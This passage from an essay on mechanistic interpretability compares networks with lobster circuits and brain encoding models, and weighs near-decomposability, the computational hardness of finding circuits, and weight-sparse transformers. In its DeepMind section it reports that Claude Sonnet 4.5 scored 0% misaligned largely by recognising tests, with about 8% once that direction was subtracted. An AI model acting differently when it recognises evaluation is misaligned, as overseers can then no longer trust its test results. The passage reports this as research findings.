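About 20% of these circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst of firing. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the normal range on every measure. Some pairs of circuits had almost identical rhythms although many of their settings differed by a factor of three or more.

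In the successful circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength that Prinz and colleagues tried, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The seventh, from the second kind of neuron to the third, was nearly always weak or absent, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Comparing many working circuits can therefore show which details matter, because those details hardly vary.

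Conversely, Prinz and colleagues found that circuits with the same synapse strengths could produce very different rhythms if their neurons had different properties. Working out what such a circuit does would therefore require knowing the properties of its neurons as well as a map of the connections and their strengths. For a transformer, the map would be enough, because all the neurons in a layer apply the same known function and the weights specify everything else.

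These results come from a model, and in *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether databases of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. Later experiments give the results some support. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many important properties of the real circuit vary two- to six-fold, which is less than in the simulations but still a wide range. A modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), selected circuits with closely similar timing and found that 7 of their 15 settings still covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

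Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for this situation, in which different structures produce the same result. Each lobster has one circuit with one set of strengths, so there is no doubt about which of the possible settings it uses. The closest parallel is with separately trained networks, such as the clock and pizza networks. The rival circuits in GPT-2 present a similar problem, but they are all parts of one network with one set of weights. The variation among lobsters is a good reason not to assume that a second network works like the first, but it is no reason to think that a single network has no definite mechanism.

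Neuroscientists distinguish outwardly similar circuits by disturbing them. According to Marder, crabs maintain the rhythm well through large changes in temperature and acidity, but extreme conditions disrupt it and reveal the hidden differences. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020) adds that some milder disturbances can reveal differences in connection strengths. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) describes one such method, injecting current, which shifts the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on those strengths. Interpretability researchers can do much the same with unusual inputs and interventions. Two networks that agree on every ordinary prompt may fail in different ways on strange ones, and the failures can show how each network works.

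Whether two lobsters have the same mechanism depends on how much detail we include. In a broad description, they all do. A pacemaker inhibits the other two kinds of neuron, which fire when the inhibition lifts. But that description can't explain why one animal's rhythm breaks down at a temperature that another's survives. Similarly, Hu and colleagues find that the algorithm a network's circuit carries out can stay much the same during training, or from a small model to a larger one, while different components take over the steps.

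### Predicting brain activity from language models

Some researchers compare language models with brains directly, by using one to predict the other. A person listens to a story in a scanner, and the researchers run a language model on the same story and save the activations from one of its layers. They then fit a formula for each small region of the brain:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

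where the a's are activations and the w's are weights chosen to give the best fit. Finally, they test the formula on text that they did not use for fitting and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, often known as a brain score. A correlation of 0.4, for example, means that the formula accounts for 16% of the variation in the recording.

He and colleagues classify such a formula as an encoding model, which measures how much of the variation in neural responses a set of features can explain. A high score shows that some of the information in the layer varies in step with activity in that part of the brain. This can help neuroscientists work out what a region responds to, but it isn't evidence that the network and the brain process the information in the same way.

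Suppose a brain region becomes more active with each word of a sentence, with its activity going 1, 2, 3, 4. Many transformers add a code for its position to each token's starting vector, and a weighted sum of those codes could also give 1, 2, 3, 4. The two would correlate perfectly, even though the listener's brain had to keep count of the words while the program supplied the transformer with the positions.

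The fitting procedure adds to the problem because it can pick out whichever activations happen to match the recording, including some that the language model hardly uses. He and colleagues quote a remark that decoding, a closely related method, "reveals the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. A weighted sum of activations has the same limitation.

Neuroscientists have used image-recognition networks to predict activity throughout the part of the visual system that identifies objects. But networks of the same general type rely on texture where people rely on shape. A network can evidently predict a good deal of the brain's activity and still recognise objects differently from the way the brain does.

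Angius and colleagues call the attempt to predict brain activity with language models "co-simulation", because each system is used to simulate and understand the other. The term is reasonable if simulating something only means predicting what it does. A tide table simulates the sea in that sense, even though nothing in it resembles the moon's gravity.

Better evidence for a shared mechanism would start with controls showing that the trained model predicts the brain recordings much better than an untrained network or a simple list of word lengths and frequencies. Researchers would then need to propose the same sequence of steps for both systems and show that disrupting a given step leads to similar mistakes in each. Disrupting a step is easy in a network, where researchers can change a single activation. In people, neuroscientists can temporarily disturb a brain region with magnetic pulses,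 but this is far less precise.

### Which inferences carry over

The rules about what counts as evidence carry over best from brains to neural networks. Decoding information from a system doesn't show that the system uses it, and damaging a component doesn't by itself reveal what the component does, whether the system is a microprocessor, a brain or a transformer. These rules concern causes and effects, so they don't depend on what the system is made of.

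Double dissociation, a way of inferring separate mechanisms from damage, works as well for neural networks as for brains. If damaging brain region A impairs language but not arithmetic, and damaging region B does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on partly separate mechanisms. Damage to A alone would be weaker evidence, because language might be the harder task. Researchers can make the same argument by ablating two sets of attention heads, provided they test both abilities after each ablation. They can conclude less from failing to find a dissociation, because later layers may have compensated for one of the ablations.

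However, when a zebra finch sings normally again after an injury, its brain has had time to change, whereas a network's weights stay the same during an ablation experiment. The trained network must therefore already have contained whatever makes up for the missing head. Once researchers subtract the part that comes from rescaling, the compensation is a clue to how the network is organised.

Generalising from one individual is safer with neural networks than with animals in one respect and riskier in another. Every copy of GPT-2 small has the same weights, so a result about one copy holds for all of them, whereas no two animals have identical brains. But the result may not hold for a model that someone else trained. Neuroscientists can record from many animals to see how much they vary, while interpretability researchers often have only one network of each kind, because training another can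 be very expensive.

Arguments from location mostly fail when applied to neural networks. Neighbouring regions of the brain are more likely to work together than distant ones, but the numbering of neurons in an MLP doesn't indicate which of them work together. Arguments from shared names fail too. Damage to the brain's attention systems has well-known effects on perception, but we have no reason to expect similar effects from ablating an attention head.

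The hardest inferences to justify are those from a mechanism in a neural network to a mechanism in the brain, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues hold that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world outside the model. If researchers worked out exactly how a language model tracks what each character in a story believes, psychologists would have a precise new hypothesis about how people do it, but they would still have to test it on people.

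## Whether large networks can be explained by their parts at all

Biologists and interpretability researchers both assume that the system they study divides into parts they can understand more or less separately, but nothing guarantees this. In a large enough network, almost every part might affect almost every other part, and an explanation in terms of parts would then have to include nearly all of them.

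### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's criterion for real units, which separates receptors from quarter-neurons, also applies to whole systems. In 1962 he called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are much stronger within its parts than between them. One of his examples was heat in a building. Suppose two corners of one room are at 30 and 20 degrees, and two corners of the room next door are at 10 and 0. Every minute, the difference between the corners of each room halves, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks by only 1%. After ten minutes, the corners of each room differ by only about 0.01 degrees, but the rooms' averages still differ by about 18 degrees. For the first few minutes, we can predict what happens in one room while ignoring the other. After that, we need to know only each room's average. Both simplifications depend on the wall, which slows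 the flow of heat between the rooms.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* describes how scientists rely on this condition when they assign tasks to parts, because they hope that each part behaves in much the same way whatever the rest of the system is doing. This strategy can fail, and the book discusses the neural networks of the time as systems on which it might.

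A transformer has no walls of this kind, because every layer reads from the same residual stream. If its computation is nearly decomposable, training must have made it so. One way to check is to ablate two components separately and then together. Suppose ablating A lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 and ablating B lowers it by 1. If ablating both lowers it by about 3, the two hardly interact on this input. If the drop is 0.5 or 8, A's contribution depends heavily on B.

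A strong interaction could just mean that A and B belong to the same part. The network would fail Simon's condition only if interactions between groups were about as strong as interactions within them, however researchers grouped the components. If circuits kept growing towards the size of the whole network as researchers demanded more accuracy, that would also suggest that the network can't be explained by its parts.

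Choosing which components to group is a separate problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that circuit discovery assumes each of its smallest units performs exactly one operation. Single neurons often violate this assumption, but that may only mean that neurons are the wrong units. Since nobody can try every possible grouping, repeated failures to find one that works can make it less likely that a network is nearly decomposable, but can't rule it out.

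### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for mechanisms is misguided from the start. Their central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Complex systems can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms, because they have emergent properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack.
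3. Scientists who study complex systems therefore begin with higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere.
4. So interpretability researchers should begin there too, and give much lower priority to neurons and circuits.

It is fair to call large networks complex systems, although how weak their connections are is an empirical question. In the circuits researchers have studied, a few components matter far more than the rest. The claim that complex systems resist reduction to mechanisms is more doubtful. Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable. A neuron is a complex system, yet biologists have explained in great detail how it releases neurotransmitter.

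Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, none of them uniquely mechanistic, and conclude that interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism. This is a good answer to the second premise if "reduced to simple mechanisms" means "explained by the smallest components". For example, a meteorologist can describe the mechanism of a storm as a mass of cold air lifting a mass of warm air, without mentioning molecules.

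But the reply doesn't show that a large network has separable parts at any level. It is also compatible with much of the conclusion, since researchers can start with higher-level properties and still look for mechanisms. Williams and colleagues themselves recommend more study of behaviour, including unexpected behaviour in edge cases and the ways models fail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then amplifies or suppresses them. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any component in isolation. A mechanist would agree that organisation matters, but amplifying a pattern shows only that it affects the model's behaviour, not what produces the pattern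 or how later layers use it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work comfortably with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, we could probably have built a far smaller model. The modular addition network could indeed be replaced by something far smaller, since a sum of five cosines outperforms it, so a short explanation of one behaviour is at least sometimes possible. They are surely right that no paragraph could explain a whole language model, but the same is true of a whole animal.

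The point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A compressed explanation will tend to leave those cases out, and they may also be the ones where the model does something dangerous.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from the field's record. In one example, researchers spent months working out which components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, were involved in a single task, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is good evidence that explanations of large models take a lot of work and are often partial. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are mostly judging practical benefits when they call the returns "roughly nonexistent", and an explanation can be correct without being useful.

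### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Some of the exceptions may come from separate mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops, so a model typically uses several at once on the same task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers.

Factual recall is another example. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" strengthen features for sports in general, while the name strengthens "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that the sport words add 2 to the scores of both "basketball" and "football", and the name adds 3 to "basketball" and takes 1 from "football". The totals are 5 and 1. The sport words raise both scores equally, so they can't explain why the model chose basketball. The name accounts for the 4-point gap, but explaining the scores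 themselves requires both.

The mechanisms can also differ greatly in quality. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game transcripts. It keeps an internal record of the board, but it also has rules that apply only when a certain square has just been played. Some of its neurons track how far the game has gone and favour moves common near the end. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other circuits that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. Such models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

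Beckmann and Queloz think the mechanisms in a mixture like this work largely in isolation and only occasionally affect one another. If so, the network is still nearly decomposable, into a great many parts. They cite a supporting experiment in which researchers measured how much small changes to different weights raised a model's average error. When the researchers removed components for which such changes had little effect on that average, the model got much worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions without a source to consult, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically.

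The hard part is then explaining how the contributions combine. Someone who understood only the circuit for logical form would expect the model to accept the argument about apples and institutions.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network has clean parts, finding them could take too long. A network of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible subsets, and a computer that tested a million per second would need nearly 13 days to try them all. With 60 neurons it would need over 36,000 years. In practice, finding the parts of a large network depends on whether a cleverer method can avoid testing every subset.

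*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many of the searches researchers would like to do on MLPs are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no method can do such a search on every network in time polynomial in the network's size. The table gives some of the results for a known set of inputs.

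| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit, up to a given size, that gives the network's answer by itself | NP-complete |
| A set of neurons, up to a given size, whose ablation changes the answer | NP-complete |
| A set of neurons, up to a given size, that transfers an answer when patched | NP-complete |
| A circuit that works, and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |
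| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Using a shallower network doesn't remove the difficulty, nor does accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on the researcher's test inputs and fail elsewhere.

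Finding a circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it takes little time. If we remove a network's neurons one by one, in any order, one of the removals must break it, because the whole network gives the answer and an empty one doesn't. We can find such a removal by testing the halfway point to learn which half contains a break, then repeatedly halving that stretch. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, but many of them may contribute nothing.

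Methods such as ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, run in polynomial time. They therefore can't be relied on to find the smallest circuit, but they are good at finding circuits that work and have some parts whose removal would break them. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this is why the circuits these methods find are interesting but contain superfluous parts and vary with the settings.

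These are worst-case results, so they concern what a method can guarantee for every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers could also translate the NP-complete problems into satisfiability, a standard logical problem that programs often solve well in practice.

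The results also do not settle whether a mechanistic explanation needs the smallest circuit, and a few superfluous neurons are only a minor problem. A network can have cleanly separable parts that are hard to find, so a difficult search does not show that it lacks them.

Researchers have continued to develop faster and more reliable searches. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it examines. It saves computation by not intervening on components during the search, but researchers would still need interventions to show that the connections it finds are causal.

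### Could the parts be incomprehensible?

A researcher could find a network's parts and still not understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no explanation could make people understand. Concepts that are merely unfamiliar don't count, because people can learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form. They ask others to prove or refute the two forms, and say that a convincing case against even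 the weak one should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

The principle would be hard to refute because Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined the class of systems it covers. If someone found an incomprehensible network, a defender could always say that it fell outside the class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be falsifiable, and they will need to state the principle more precisely before it meets the same standard.

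A feature that nobody understands yet is weak evidence against the principle that networks can be explained by their parts, as the history of Othello-GPT shows. Researchers first tried to read from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Linear classifiers did badly, while more flexible ones had error rates as low as 1.7%, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Other researchers then trained linear classifiers to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These classifiers could read the whole board almost perfectly, which showed that the earlier ones had failed because they were trained on different concepts from the ones the model used.

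Stronger evidence against explanatory optimism would be a set of features that reliably control important behaviour but that people still can't learn to predict after years of effort with good tools and teaching. If this happened across many models, the principle would look much less plausible. It could also be true but not help much, since someone might understand each of 34 million features when shown it and still not know what they will do together.

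### Lowering the aim, keeping it, or changing the network

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team lists obstacles it doesn't expect to disappear soon, including superposition, self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and models that now reason in long chains and call other software. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and proposes to judge all interpretability work by how well it does on concrete tasks.

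The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests was 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

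This was a valuable result, but it isn't a mechanistic explanation, and the DeepMind team doesn't present it as one. The team's standard still allows for understanding, because a task can be to make a prediction from a hypothesis about a model and check it. The team also has good reason to want such tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders copy activations, and later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about what the autoencoders were good for.

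Others still defend the ambitious aim. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the pragmatic alternative and describes pure mechanistic work as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar case, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The commenter is right, but Newton could check his theory against the planets' orbits long before it had many uses, so researchers can pursue mechanisms out of curiosity and still be expected to make testable predictions.

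Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

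They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
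2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the other signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. These components are much closer to Simon's rooms than anything in GPT-2 small is.

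Another circuit counts how deeply one list is nested inside another. The model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the whole text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. In a list of 20 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.1, so the model should wrongly treat the list as not nested. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted an exception that the original tests had missed, which is the best kind of argument for the ambitious aim.

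A follow-up, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuit search could produce misleading ones. One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

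In another test, a sentence mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they had used a rule that the model evidently doesn't rely on.

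The follow-up attributes the problem to the method of extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. It also replaces ablated activations with zeros instead of averages, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) instead tests whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training data, without extracting a circuit for one task.

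Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable ones, because they are extremely inefficient to train and run. They have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study ordinary models, they train a sparse model alongside one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations before every attention block and MLP. They train the sparse model to keep the output the same when the computation crosses from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is still a replacement that might work differently from the original. But it has to match the original at every bridge, so it can skip fewer intermediate steps than a cross-layer transcoder can.
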